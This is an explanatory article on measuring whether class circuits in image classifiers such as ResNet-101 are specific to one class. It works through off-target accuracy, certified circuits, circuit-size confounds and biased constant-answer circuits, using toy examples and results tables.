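# Measuring whether a circuit in an image model is specific to one class

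## What a class circuit is and what "specific" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including "African crocodile", "zebra" and many breeds of dog. The classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers that each work on the output of the layer below. In a convolutional network, one of the two common designs, a layer consists of hundreds of channels. A channel is a pattern detector that the network slides across the picture to produce a map with high values where the pattern occurs. The last layer turns the final maps into 1,000 numbers called logits, one per class, and the model returns the class with the highest logit.

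The patterns grow more elaborate with depth. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) explains that filters for edges at a given angle usually come first, then curve detectors, then units that respond to whole categories of object. It also recounts how Olah and colleagues traced one such progression by hand in the network InceptionV1. A unit that responds to cars takes its strongest inputs from three units in the layer below, which respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. These four units and the links between them form a circuit, a part of the network that does an identifiable job. A class circuit is the subset of channels, neurons or connections that researchers consider responsible for recognising one class, the target class. A picture of anything else is a non-target image.

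Wheels are also useful for recognising buses. A feature that helps the model recognise many classes, such as an edge or a fur texture, is a generic feature, and ordinary networks have many of them. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the term "filter-class entanglement" for a many-to-many relation in which one filter serves several classes and one class draws on many filters. To get filters that respond to only one or a few classes, they had to add a gate during training that lets a filter's activation through only for images of the class it belongs to. Without such training, there is no reason to expect a network's features to divide neatly by class, so how much of any given class circuit is specific to that class remains an open question.

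### Finding a circuit and running it alone

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a typical method for finding a class circuit. The method runs images of one class through a network, which in the paper's main experiments is the convolutional network ResNet-101. It then scores each channel at the output of the network's four main blocks, 3,840 channels in all, for its importance to the class. The score may be the channel's mean activation on those images, an estimate of how much it contributed to the output ("relevance"), or its rank among the other channels on each image. The top-scoring fraction of each layer's channels forms the circuit, and that fraction is the circuit size, K. A circuit can include most of the channels, as the ordinary relevance circuits in this study perform best at K = 0.70, which is about 2,700 channels.

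*Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient descent to learn an on-off switch for every channel, with one set of switches per class. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) studies vision transformers and selects connections instead of channels. Its method goes through the connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely reduces the target logit's lead. On one standard transformer, the resulting circuits keep fewer than 10% of the connections and still classify the target class almost perfectly. K is comparable only between circuits made of the same kind of part, because a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the channels are different quantities.

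All these groups check their circuits with some form of keep-only test, in which they switch off or replace everything outside the circuit and score the model's answers. Anani and colleagues set every channel outside the circuit to zero and measure the share of target-class images the model still classifies correctly. This share is the target accuracy, and they write its average over 100 classes as cACC.

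Components outside the circuit can also be set to values other than zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets each one to its mean activation over a dataset. Żukowska and colleagues take the values from a copy of the same picture in which a second program has replaced the object with plausible background. The rest of the network then still processes a realistic scene, so the circuit has to supply only what the object adds. The same circuit could well score differently under the three methods.

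Faithfulness is the general name for what the keep-only test measures, namely how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the common formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is any measure of performance, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with everything removed. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty model, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the full model. The score can exceed 1. In experiments by Anani and colleagues, the ordinary relevance circuits reach a target accuracy of 86%, against 81% for the full model on the same classes. If the empty model scores about zero, that is a faithfulness of roughly 1.06. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sensibly caps such values at 1, because the aim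 was to reproduce the model and a circuit that outperforms it has not done so.

The removal test does the reverse. It switches off the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and measures which classes lose accuracy. Accuracy on the circuit's own class should collapse if that class depends on the circuit, but a circuit can be enough for its class without being necessary to it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) reports examples of this after applying both tests to small classifiers that several parties trained jointly on unevenly divided data. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, removing a class's circuit took accuracy on that class to near zero almost every time. "Bird" was the exception, because the network had backup pathways that could still classify birds. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures,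 the best-recognised classes also tended to stay accurate without their circuits.

### Why accuracy on the target class is not enough

Scoring 95% on the keep-only test for crocodiles doesn't show that a circuit is specific to crocodiles. The whole network also passes that test, and it recognises 999 other classes.

A circuit can meet the formal definition of a class circuit without being specific to the class. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful for a task if M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε, where M is performance on the task, E is the full set of connections, E_C is the set of connections in the circuit, and ε is a small tolerance. They define a class circuit as a faithful circuit together with a performance measure and a set of images that the model correctly assigns to the class. The faithfulness condition doesn't involve images of other classes, and even the entire model satisfies it for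 any ε, because the difference is then exactly zero.

Requiring a circuit to be small rules out the whole model, but it doesn't show that a circuit of 2,700 channels, or of 1,300, is specific to one class. There is no known size below which a circuit must lose the ability to recognise other classes, so we have to measure its off-target accuracy, which is its accuracy on images from those classes. When Anani and colleagues tested the unpruned ResNet-101, it correctly classified 81% of target images and 83% of images from other classes.

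A sub-network can score highly on its target class without being specific to it. Hu and colleagues took networks whose accuracy on most ImageNet classes was between 70% and 90%, extracted one sub-network per class, and found that accuracy on the assigned class rose above 90% in nearly every case. They read this as evidence that each sub-network is tied to its class. But their procedure learns the switches from images of the target class only, and the part of its objective that concerns classification rewards only a high score for that class. For the crocodile class, switches that made the network answer "crocodile" to every image would satisfy that part perfectly. The rise in accuracy could therefore mean that the switches removed distracting evidence for rival classes, or merely that they biased the network towards one answer.

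### Three claims under one word

Researchers use "specific" in different senses when they describe circuits. Anani and colleagues require a specific circuit to keep the information that predicts the target class and drop the broader features that allow correct answers on other classes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) study language models, where each circuit is for a task, such as addition, instead of a class. They test whether removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022) describes a classifier that assigns each class its own set of sub-networks, and tests whether the sub-networks for one class, kept alone, work as a yes-or-no detector for that class.

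Calling a circuit "specific" to a class can mean three things. *Isolation* means that the circuit, run alone, cannot recognise other classes. *Discrimination* means that the circuit, run alone, produces no false alarms, which are outputs of its target class when the picture shows something else. *Exclusive need* means that the model recognises other classes as well without the circuit as with it.

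A toy classifier shows how these senses of "specific" can differ. It has one edge channel, active on every picture, and one channel for each of many classes, such as scales for "crocodile", stripes for "zebra" and ribs for "umbrella". A class channel outputs 1 if its pattern is in the picture and the edge channel is on, and 0 otherwise. Each class's logit is its channel's value plus a small fixed offset, always less than 1. The offsets are in the last layer and stay in place whichever channels are switched off. If every class channel outputs 0, the classifier picks the class with the largest offset.

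| Proposed crocodile circuit | Target accuracy | Isolation | Discrimination | Exclusive need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% | fails | holds | fails |
| Edges and scales, default answer "umbrella" | 100% | holds | holds | fails |
| Edges and scales, default answer "crocodile" | 100% | holds | fails | fails |
| Scales only, default answer "umbrella" | 0% | holds | holds | holds |

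Two of the rows have the same circuit and differ only in an offset outside it. On a zebra picture the stripes channel is off, so every logit falls back to its offset and the answer is the default class. If the default is "umbrella", the circuit is wrong about the zebra but raises no false alarm. It also gets real umbrellas right by luck, which barely reduces its isolation in a list of 1,000 classes. If the default is "crocodile", the circuit calls every picture a crocodile. Its isolation is intact because it still cannot recognise a zebra, but it can no longer tell crocodiles from anything else.

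The column for exclusive need points to a harder problem. A circuit must include the edge channel to run by itself from pixels to logit, but it must leave that channel out if the network is to recognise zebras without the circuit. The conflict is less stark in real networks, which have many edge detectors, some of which can stand in for others. But it should remain wherever classes share their early layers, and a circuit that does well on the keep-only test may, for the same reason, do badly on the removal test for other classes. A circuit can also fail isolation even when another class doesn't depend on it. Suppose a network has two routes to "zebra" and the crocodile circuit contains one of them. The circuit alone will recognise zebras, so isolation fails, but the network can still recognise them by the other route when the circuit is removed.

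Good discrimination is not evidence that anything has been isolated, because the whole model also discriminates well, and not only in the toy example. A network that classifies 83% of non-target images correctly can mislabel at most 17% of them as crocodiles, and in practice its errors are spread over many classes. *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* likewise observes that the complete network already works as a detector for any one class if one reads only that class's logit.

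Which claim is needed depends on how the circuit will be used. An explanation, such as that the model recognizes crocodiles by their teeth, requires at least isolation. Otherwise it will include features the model uses for everything else. Auditing has a similar requirement. Rajaram and colleagues mention skin-lesion classifiers that came to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. To find such a shortcut in the circuit for "malignant", an auditor has to distinguish it from features that are present for every diagnosis.

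Editing a model calls for exclusive need. Rajaram and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text and is easily misled by words written in a picture. When they removed a circuit that reads text, accuracy on traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them rose from 3% to 87%. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for three weapon classes to reduce the effect of danger-related words inserted into captions. Measured susceptibility fell from 11.7% to about 5%, while ordinary image retrieval stayed about the same, a result relevant to exclusive need. Their defence against text written along the border of an image had a larger side effect, lowering accuracy on untouched ImageNet pictures from 57.1% to 49.9%.

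Li and Subramani found much less specific circuits in language models. For circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the large components of a transformer, removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. If a crocodile circuit in an image model were this unspecific, an engineer who removed it to stop false crocodile labels would also damage the model's ability to recognize zebras.

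## Accuracy on images of other classes

The simplest way to test isolation is to run a crocodile circuit on its own and give it pictures of zebras, umbrellas and buses. If it still names them correctly, it contains what the network needs to recognise them, and much of it can't be specific to crocodiles. Anani and colleagues make this argument in the March 2026 preprint of *Certified Circuits*, where they score each circuit on its own class and on others. Target accuracy is

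cACC = (1/|Y|) Σ CA(C_c, D_c), summed over the classes c in Y

Here Y is the set of classes under test, C_c is the circuit for class c, and D_c is a set of images of that class. CA is the share of those images that the network labels correctly with only the circuit running. The preprint defines off-target accuracy in words. In the same notation it would be

oACC = (1/|Y|) Σ CA(C_c, N_c), summed over the classes c in Y

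where N_c is a set of images from classes other than c. An answer counts as correct only if it is the image's own class, so calling a zebra an umbrella lowers off-target accuracy as much as calling it a crocodile.

High off-target accuracy is strong evidence that a circuit is not specific to its class. A circuit that picks the right label out of 1,000 for most zebra pictures has kept enough information to recognise zebras. Low off-target accuracy is weaker evidence that a circuit is specific, because a circuit can fail on zebras when only one necessary part is missing. For example, a crocodile circuit could contain all 1,792 channels from the first three of the network's four blocks and a few dozen crocodile channels from the last. Its off-target accuracy would be close to zero because the logit for "zebra" would get almost no useful input, even though other classes also use nearly all of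 the circuit's channels.

The test removes channels by setting them to zero, which can also cause a low score. Zero is the lowest value these channels can take, and the later layers never received so many zeros at once in training. Those layers may fail to use information about zebras that is still present in the remaining channels. If off-target accuracy stayed low with the removed channels set to their average values instead, this explanation would be much less likely.

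### The protocol

Anani and colleagues picked their 100 ImageNet classes at random. The four blocks of ResNet-101 have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 candidate channels, and the discovery method keeps the same fraction K of the channels in each block. At K = 0.70, it keeps about 179, 358, 717 and 1,434 channels.

Of the three scoring rules (activation, relevance and rank), only relevance depends on how the network uses a channel. A channel can be very active on crocodile pictures but have little influence on the answer "crocodile". The activation and rank rules both use only activity, but the rank rule ranks the channels separately on each image, so a few images with very large values can't push a channel to the top.

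The keep-only test sets channels to zero only at the four block outputs. The many layers inside each block still process the remaining channels, and the final layer still produces all 1,000 logits. A circuit in this study is therefore a selection of channels at the four block outputs, and the test measures how much information passes through those channels.

On ImageNet, discovery and target-accuracy scoring both use the images in D_c, which probably inflates target accuracy a little. This overlap doesn't inflate off-target accuracy in the same way, because discovery uses no images from N_c.

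The preprint does not specify which non-target images N_c contained or how many. If N_c had contained the images of the other 99 classes, with the same number for each class, every image would count equally often in the average over all 100 circuits, and the full model's off-target accuracy would exactly equal its target accuracy. The preprint's figures are 83% and 81%, so N_c was probably something else, such as images from all 999 other classes or a random sample of them.

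The choice matters because the average accuracy over many classes can be low even when the circuit recognises a few of them very well. If N_c covers 999 classes evenly, a circuit that recognises ten of them perfectly and the rest not at all has an off-target accuracy of 1%. For the African crocodile, those ten could be the American alligator and nine kinds of lizard. Such a circuit would be specific to large reptiles, and only a breakdown by class would show this.

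### How certification selects channels

The main purpose of *Certified Circuits* was to make circuits stable. Ordinary discovery methods can return a noticeably different circuit for the same class if a researcher swaps a few photographs. Certification wraps around such a method and keeps only the channels whose selection doesn't depend on a few particular images.

The program first drops each photograph of the class independently with probability 0.6. In the ICML version of the study, each class has 50 photographs, so about 20 remain. The discovery method then runs on the remaining photographs and returns a circuit. The program repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions and counts how often each channel appears in the circuit.

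The program treats each channel's count as a vote on whether to include that channel. With a threshold τ of 0.95, it certifies a channel as "in" if its probability of selection is above 0.95, certifies it as "out" if its probability of being left out is above 0.95, and otherwise abstains. Only channels certified as "in" belong to the final circuit, so in the keep-only test an abstention has the same effect as an "out". Anani and colleagues illustrate this with a crocodile circuit that keeps channels for features such as teeth and loses unstable ones that respond to birds.

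The abstention rule comes from work on labelling every pixel of an image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) adds random noise to an image many times and leaves unlabelled any pixel whose class keeps changing. Anani and colleagues treat each channel as a pixel with two possible labels, "in" and "out", and delete photographs instead of adding noise.

A thousand runs give only an estimate of the true probability, so the ICML version includes a statistical test. It uses one batch of runs to guess whether each channel is "in" or "out" and a fresh batch to test the guess, because using the same votes for both would bias the result. The test allows a total error probability of 0.001, divided among all 3,840 channels. By an exact binomial calculation, a channel then needs about 982 of 1,000 votes to pass, which is stricter than the nominal 95%.

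The guarantee has a radius r, the number of changes to the set of photographs that it covers. A change can be an added, removed or replaced photograph. The formula is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where p is the deletion probability and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, which rounds down to 1.

The formula rests on a bound that Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) proved in *RS-Del* for malware detectors, where the changes are to the bytes of a program. If a channel has selection probability μ on the original photographs, then after r changes its probability is still at least μ − 1 + pʳ. If one photograph is replaced, the random deletion removes it anyway with probability p = 0.6, and the discovery method then gets exactly the same input as before. The replacement can make a difference only in the other 40% of cases, so at worst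 a channel's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. After two changes the lower bound is 0.95 − 1 + 0.36 = 0.31, and the majority is no longer certain.

The theorem in the preprint covers *fewer* than r changes, which for r = 1 means no changes at all. The ICML version's appendix corrects this to "up to r", in line with the theorem that Huang and colleagues proved. The theorem is also worded too strongly. It states that certification on the altered photographs would reach the same decision about each certified channel, but the proof only shows that the channel keeps its majority. A channel that fell to 0.55 would still have a majority but be far below the threshold of 0.95, so a new round of certification would leave it out.

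A guarantee against one changed photograph is modest, but more data allows a much larger one. At a deletion probability of 0.99, the radius is 59, meaning the guarantee covers up to 59 changed photographs. This doesn't work with 50 photographs per class, because the average run keeps less than one. With 1,000 per class, Anani and colleagues found that circuits certified at this radius still had higher target accuracy than uncertified ones on every image set they tried. They also repeated the certification 40 times with different random deletions. Two certified circuits for the same class had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.973, which is the number of channels in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

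None of these steps involves an image from another class. Certification selects for stability across crocodile photographs, so an edge channel that scores highly on every photograph would pass easily. If certified circuits turn out to be more specific, that is an empirical finding that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The results on ImageNet

Anani and colleagues varied K and, for each kind of circuit, chose the size with the highest target accuracy. An appendix to the preprint lists the off-target accuracy at that size. For certified circuits, K is the fraction of channels left after abstention.

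| Circuit | Target accuracy (cACC) | Off-target accuracy (oACC) | Size (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81% | 83% | 1.00 |
| Relevance, uncertified | 86% | 67% | 0.70 |
| Relevance, certified | 96% | 1% | 0.34 |
| Activation, uncertified | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |
| Activation, certified | 84% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Rank, uncertified | 49% | 45% | 0.80 |
| Rank, certified | 83% | 79% | 0.69 |

By this measure, the uncertified circuits are not specific to one class. A relevance circuit with 30% of its channels removed still correctly classifies two thirds of the images from other classes. Anyone examining it to learn how the network recognises crocodiles would mostly be looking at a general-purpose classifier.

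Under the relevance rule, certification lowers accuracy on images of other classes to 1% and raises accuracy on the target class to 96%, well above the full model's 81%. This is the study's strongest evidence that a small set of channels can work for one class and almost no other.

The activation rule gives a much weaker result. Off-target accuracy falls by 12 points, but the certified circuits still reach 65%, more than three quarters of the full model's score. These circuits are stable but retain most of what the network needs to recognize other classes, so certification evidently doesn't guarantee that a circuit is specific to one class.

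Under the rank rule, certification raised off-target accuracy from 45% to 79%, so the preprint's general statement that certified circuits have lower accuracy on images of other classes is wrong for one of its three rules. The uncertified rank circuits performed poorly on both target and off-target images, with a target accuracy of only 49%, and certification restored both accuracies almost to the level of the full model. The gap between target and off-target accuracy was 4 points both before and after certification, whereas under the relevance rule it grew from 19 points to 95.

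The rank result may be due more to a weak baseline than to certification. Anani and colleagues later published a revised version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with new experiments on transformers and new headline figures. In that version, the uncertified rank circuits already reach a target accuracy of 81%, and certification raises this only to 82%. Whatever weakened the rank circuits in the preprint probably also lowered their off-target accuracy, in which case the rise of 34 points would be largely an artefact.

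The appendix of the ICML version compares the three rules again, with error estimates, but only on target accuracy and size. The off-target figures in the table above all come from the preprint and shouldn't be combined with the later target accuracies. Even the full model's score on the target classes changed, from 81% in the preprint to 78% in the ICML version, so the experiments can't have been identical.

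### Circuit size as a rival explanation

The certified relevance circuits have about 1,300 channels, compared with about 2,700 for the uncertified ones. Removing another 1,400 channels from a network will probably make it recognise fewer things, whichever channels are removed. The fall in accuracy from 67% to 1% combines the effects of keeping fewer channels and selecting them differently, and the table can't separate the two.

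Choosing each circuit at its best target accuracy is a reasonable way to compare target accuracies but a poor way to compare off-target accuracies, because it fixes neither the size nor the quantity of interest. Two discovery methods could have identical off-target accuracy at every size and still look very different in the table because their target accuracy peaks at different values of K. Anani and colleagues attribute the decline of target accuracy in large circuits to competing features from the extra channels. If they are right, some of the loss of specificity comes from size alone.

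There is also a reason to expect certified circuits to resemble smaller uncertified ones. Under the relevance rule, a channel's score in any one run is its average over the 20 or so surviving photographs. To be selected in nearly every run, a channel has to clear the cutoff by a margin, which must be larger the more its score varies between photographs. If all channels varied equally, certification would only raise the cutoff, giving the same result as an ordinary circuit with a lower K. Certified and ordinary circuits of the same size can differ only because some channels have high but erratic scores and others have slightly lower but steady ones.

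This difference clearly matters for target accuracy in ResNet-101. The certified circuit with K = 0.34 reaches 96%, while the best uncertified relevance circuit of any size that Anani and colleagues tried reaches 86%. The ICML version also includes a control, a majority vote that keeps every channel selected in more than half of the runs. It improves on a single run, but the certified circuits still have considerably higher target accuracy. The gain therefore comes partly from the strict threshold and not just from averaging over many runs.

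The gain is much smaller in the other type of network tested, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), where the best target accuracies of certified and uncertified circuits differ by at most about 2 points. If certification improves specificity by removing channels that interfere with the target class, this model may have few such channels to remove.

A similar argument from the peak does not work for off-target accuracy. The uncertified relevance circuits score 67% at K = 0.70, and at K = 0.34 they could score anything from about zero up to a similar figure. Settling this requires plotting off-target accuracy against K for both certified and uncertified circuits, under the same scoring rule, so that circuits of the same size can be compared. If the two curves coincided, the improvement in specificity would be an effect of size, and a researcher could get it without certification by lowering K.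 If the certified curve ran well below the other, the improvement would come from the selection itself.

Anani and colleagues publish curves of this kind for target accuracy in the preprint and in the appendix of the ICML version, but neither has one for off-target accuracy. In the ImageNet results, the certified and uncertified circuits closest in size use different scoring rules. Certified rank circuits with K = 0.69 have an off-target accuracy of 79%, and uncertified relevance circuits with K = 0.70 have 67%. This 12-point difference shows that size alone doesn't determine off-target accuracy. The certified circuits are the less specific ones here, which suggests that the scoring rule can matter more than certification.

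Producing the missing curve would take little compute. The slow part of discovery is computing each channel's score on each photograph, and the program can store those scores and reuse them for every random deletion. In the ICML version, this cuts the time for 1,000 runs on one class from about 17 minutes to 2.4 seconds. Finding circuits of ten sizes for each of 100 classes would take about 40 minutes on the same hardware. Running each circuit on 5,000 non-target images would then take five million passes through the network, which a single modern graphics card can do in hours.

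It would also be fair to compare the methods at equal target accuracy, because a researcher who wants a crocodile circuit usually cares about reaching a certain accuracy and would accept a few hundred more channels to get it. Plotting off-target accuracy against target accuracy, with K varying along each curve, would show which method has the better trade-off between the two. The uncertified relevance circuits don't reach 96% target accuracy at any size tested, so the curves would overlap only up to 86%, but that range is enough for a useful comparison.

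### Shifted datasets

The preprint also reports off-target accuracy for the ImageNet circuits on images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs. OOD-CV has objects in unusual settings, ImageNet-A has natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-C has artificially degraded photographs, here blurred ones. The table gives off-target accuracy before and after certification.

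| Test images | Full model | Relevance | Activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (blur) | 62% | 36% → 0% | 40% → 20% | 27% → 28% |
| OOD-CV | 15% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 2% |
| ImageNet-A | 9% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 1% → 2% |

Anani and colleagues report large percentage reductions on these datasets, including 85% for relevance circuits on OOD-CV and 77% on ImageNet-A. Both reductions start from scores that round to 0%, so each is a drop of less than half a percentage point. On a test set of a few hundred images, that could be one or two of them.

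There was little room for improvement on these two datasets. The full model, which isn't specific to any class, has an off-target accuracy of only 9% on ImageNet-A because the photographs are hard to classify. Taken alone, that figure would make the full model look far more specific than the certified activation circuits, which score 65% on ordinary ImageNet images. Off-target accuracy is therefore meaningful only relative to the full model's score on the same images.

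The blurred images are more informative because the full model still gets 62% of them right. They show the same pattern as ordinary ImageNet, with a collapse under the relevance rule, a partial fall under the activation rule and no improvement under the rank rule. The difference in circuit size is again a problem, since the uncertified circuits have K = 0.70 under all three rules and the certified ones have 0.34, 0.50 and 0.59.

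On OOD-CV and ImageNet-A, some of the sizes match much more closely. Uncertified and certified rank circuits have K = 0.40 and 0.38 on OOD-CV, and 0.60 and 0.58 on ImageNet-A. These would be nearly ideal same-size comparisons, but every score in them is between 1% and 2%.

Anani and colleagues also chose the best size separately for each set of test images, so the shifted results and the ImageNet results come from different circuits. The uncertified relevance circuits that score 0% on OOD-CV have K = 0.40, while those that score 67% on ImageNet have K = 0.70. Someone using a crocodile circuit has to choose one size before knowing which images it will be given. They would need to know the off-target accuracy of one fixed circuit across all the datasets.

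A fourth collection, ImageNet-O, contains objects from categories outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so none of the network's possible answers is correct in the ordinary sense. The preprint nevertheless lists an accuracy of 81% for the full model. For the relevance circuits, it lists an off-target accuracy of 26% before certification and 4% after. Without a definition of a correct answer for these images, the fall from 26% to 4% can't count as evidence of isolation.

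## Telling a class detector from a circuit that always gives the same answer

Suppose a crocodile circuit, run alone, makes the network answer "crocodile" to every image. Target accuracy is 100% because every crocodile picture gets the right label, and off-target accuracy is 0% because every other picture gets the wrong one. These are the best scores a circuit can get, but this one may contain no information about crocodiles.

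In the extreme case, the keep-only test switches off all 3,840 channels of ResNet-101. Every image then gets the label of the class with the largest offset in the final layer, as in the earlier toy classifier, so an empty circuit has perfect scores for that one class out of 1,000.

The certified relevance circuits in the March preprint have a target accuracy of 96% and an off-target accuracy of 1%, close to the scores of a circuit that always answers with its target class. These accuracies don't give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-target images that the circuit assigns to its target class. That rate can't exceed 100% minus the off-target accuracy, so its limit is 33% for the uncertified relevance circuits but 99% for the certified ones. This leaves the most doubt about whether the circuits with the best isolation scores can tell their target class from the others.

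### How pruning produces a constant answer

A toy final layer with four channels and two classes is enough to show the mechanism. The layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the channels' activations.

| | Scales | Water | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "crocodile" | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight for "dog" | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation on a crocodile picture | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
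| Activation on a dog picture | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With all four channels, the dog picture gets a crocodile logit of 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.1 and a dog logit of 3.05. The crocodile picture gets a crocodile logit of 2.7 and a dog logit of −0.4, so both pictures get the right label.

If we keep only scales and water, the crocodile picture gets 2.8 for "crocodile" and −0.6 for "dog", so its label doesn't change. The dog picture gets 0.9 for "crocodile" and 0.05 for "dog", so its label becomes "crocodile".

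The same thing happens with any other picture. In the full layer, the lead of "crocodile" over "dog" is

lead = 3 × scales + 0.5 × water − 3 × fur − 2 × ears

Activations in this layer, like the block outputs in ResNet-101, can't be negative. Scales and water can therefore only raise the lead, and fur and ears can only lower it. The pruning removed fur and ears, which were all the evidence against "crocodile", and kept scales and water, so the lead is never below zero.

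A discovery method that uses only crocodile pictures will choose this circuit. On the crocodile picture, the four channels contribute 2, 0.8, −0.1 and 0 to the crocodile logit, so a relevance ranking puts scales and water first. An activation ranking gives the same order. Fur and ears make a difference only when the picture contains a dog, and the method never runs the network on dog pictures.

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to split trained classifiers into reusable modules, one per class. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* that a network masked for one class assigns every input to that class. They give this as the reason for a design decision and don't report a measured rate. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan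 (2021) remove the parts of a network that are inactive on one class's images and describe the result as a "single-class classifier". *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) warns of the same outcome in networks that process sequences.

Both decomposition studies address this by putting back some of the parts that are active on examples of other classes. In the toy layer, putting back fur gives the dog picture a crocodile logit of −0.1 and a dog logit of 2.05, so the false alarm disappears. But the circuit can now recognise dogs, so its discrimination has improved while its isolation has worsened. A circuit made of connections could keep the link from fur to the crocodile logit and cut the link from fur to the dog logit, whereas a circuit made of whole channels has to keep both or neither.

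Changing the offset also removes the false alarm. If we subtract 1 from the two-channel circuit's crocodile logit, the dog picture gets −0.1 for crocodile and 0.05 for dog, and the crocodile picture gets 1.8 for crocodile and −0.6 for dog, so both labels are right. The circuit had enough information to tell the two pictures apart, but its crocodile logit was too high on both. A circuit that always gives the same answer may therefore have useful information but a badly placed threshold, or it may have no information, like the empty circuit.

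### Circuits that outperform the full model

A circuit biased towards "crocodile" will do better than the full model on crocodile pictures, especially difficult ones. The ICML version of *Certified Circuits* reports many circuits that do better than the full model. The table shows target accuracy on ResNet-101.

| Test images | Full model | Relevance, uncertified | Relevance, certified | Activation, certified |
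|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 82% |
| ImageNet-C (blur) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 71% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 54% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 36% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 90% |

The gap is widest on ImageNet-A, and how this dataset was built explains the full model's 7%. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet-101. They deleted a photograph if either network classified it correctly or gave its correct class more than 15% confidence. The remaining photographs are clear but fool this kind of network.

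Anani and colleagues attribute the jump from 7% to 94% to the removal of distracting features. They think the unstable channels that certification drops are probably spurious and compete with the real evidence for the class. Independent work by Hendrycks and colleagues supports the idea that distractions cause many of these errors. They found that classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. On different frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". An alligator circuit without the channels for cliffs and lynxes could well classify these frames correctly.

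The rival explanation is that the circuits are biased towards their target class. This is an inference from the published figures, which don't include the test that would settle it, but the toy layer shows that bias could produce such a jump. Suppose a crocodile is half hidden behind a fur rug, and the activations are 0.3 for scales, 0.5 for water, 0.8 for fur and 0.2 for ears. The full layer wrongly labels it a dog, scoring 0.1 for "crocodile" and 1.75 for "dog". The two-channel circuit scores 1.1 and −0.05, so it labels the image correctly. Leaving out the other two channels does remove a distraction, and the circuit beats the full layer on hard crocodiles, but it also labels every dog a crocodile.

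Bias is the easier explanation for the figures in the table. The full model's accuracy ranges from 7% to 81% across the five datasets, while the certified relevance circuits stay between 92% and 98%. A circuit that always gives the same answer would have the same accuracy on every dataset, because the difficulty of the photographs wouldn't affect it. A very robust detector could also produce nearly constant scores, but it would have to be better than people, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who helped build ImageNet-A label about 90% of its images correctly.

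Comparing the circuits with people or with the full model also gives the circuits an unfair advantage. The experimenter runs the alligator circuit on alligator pictures and the umbrella circuit on umbrella pictures, so the choice of circuit already depends on the correct answer. The full model has to pick a label without this hint. A circuit that is merely biased towards its own class benefits from the hint on every test image.

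Even choosing the circuit size by target accuracy favours biased circuits, because a constant "crocodile" has the highest target accuracy possible.

ImageNet-O provides the most direct evidence of false alarms. It contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the photographs that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. For instance, ImageNet has a class for triceratops, and ImageNet-O has pictures of *T. rex*. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists 200 classes, from goldfish to acorn, all of them ordinary ImageNet classes.

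The label counted as correct on these pictures is most plausibly the ImageNet class that ResNet-50 wrongly chose. If Anani and colleagues used that label, their "target accuracy" on ImageNet-O is a false-alarm rate. The triceratops circuit would classify pictures that contain no triceratops as "triceratops", and the certified relevance circuits would make this kind of error 98% of the time. The full model's 81% would mean, unsurprisingly, that ResNet-101 repeats most of ResNet-50's mistakes. But a circuit that kept only the true features of a triceratops should make fewer of these mistakes than the full model, and the certified circuits would make more.

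The pictures in ImageNet-O are unusually deceptive, so a rate of 98% there wouldn't imply a similar rate on pictures of zebras and umbrellas. The circuits also can't be completely constant, because they miss 2% to 8% of their targets. To tell the two explanations apart, one would run the alligator circuit on the ImageNet-A pictures of the other 199 classes and count how often it answers "alligator". The count should be low if the circuit works by removing distractions and high if it is biased toward that answer.

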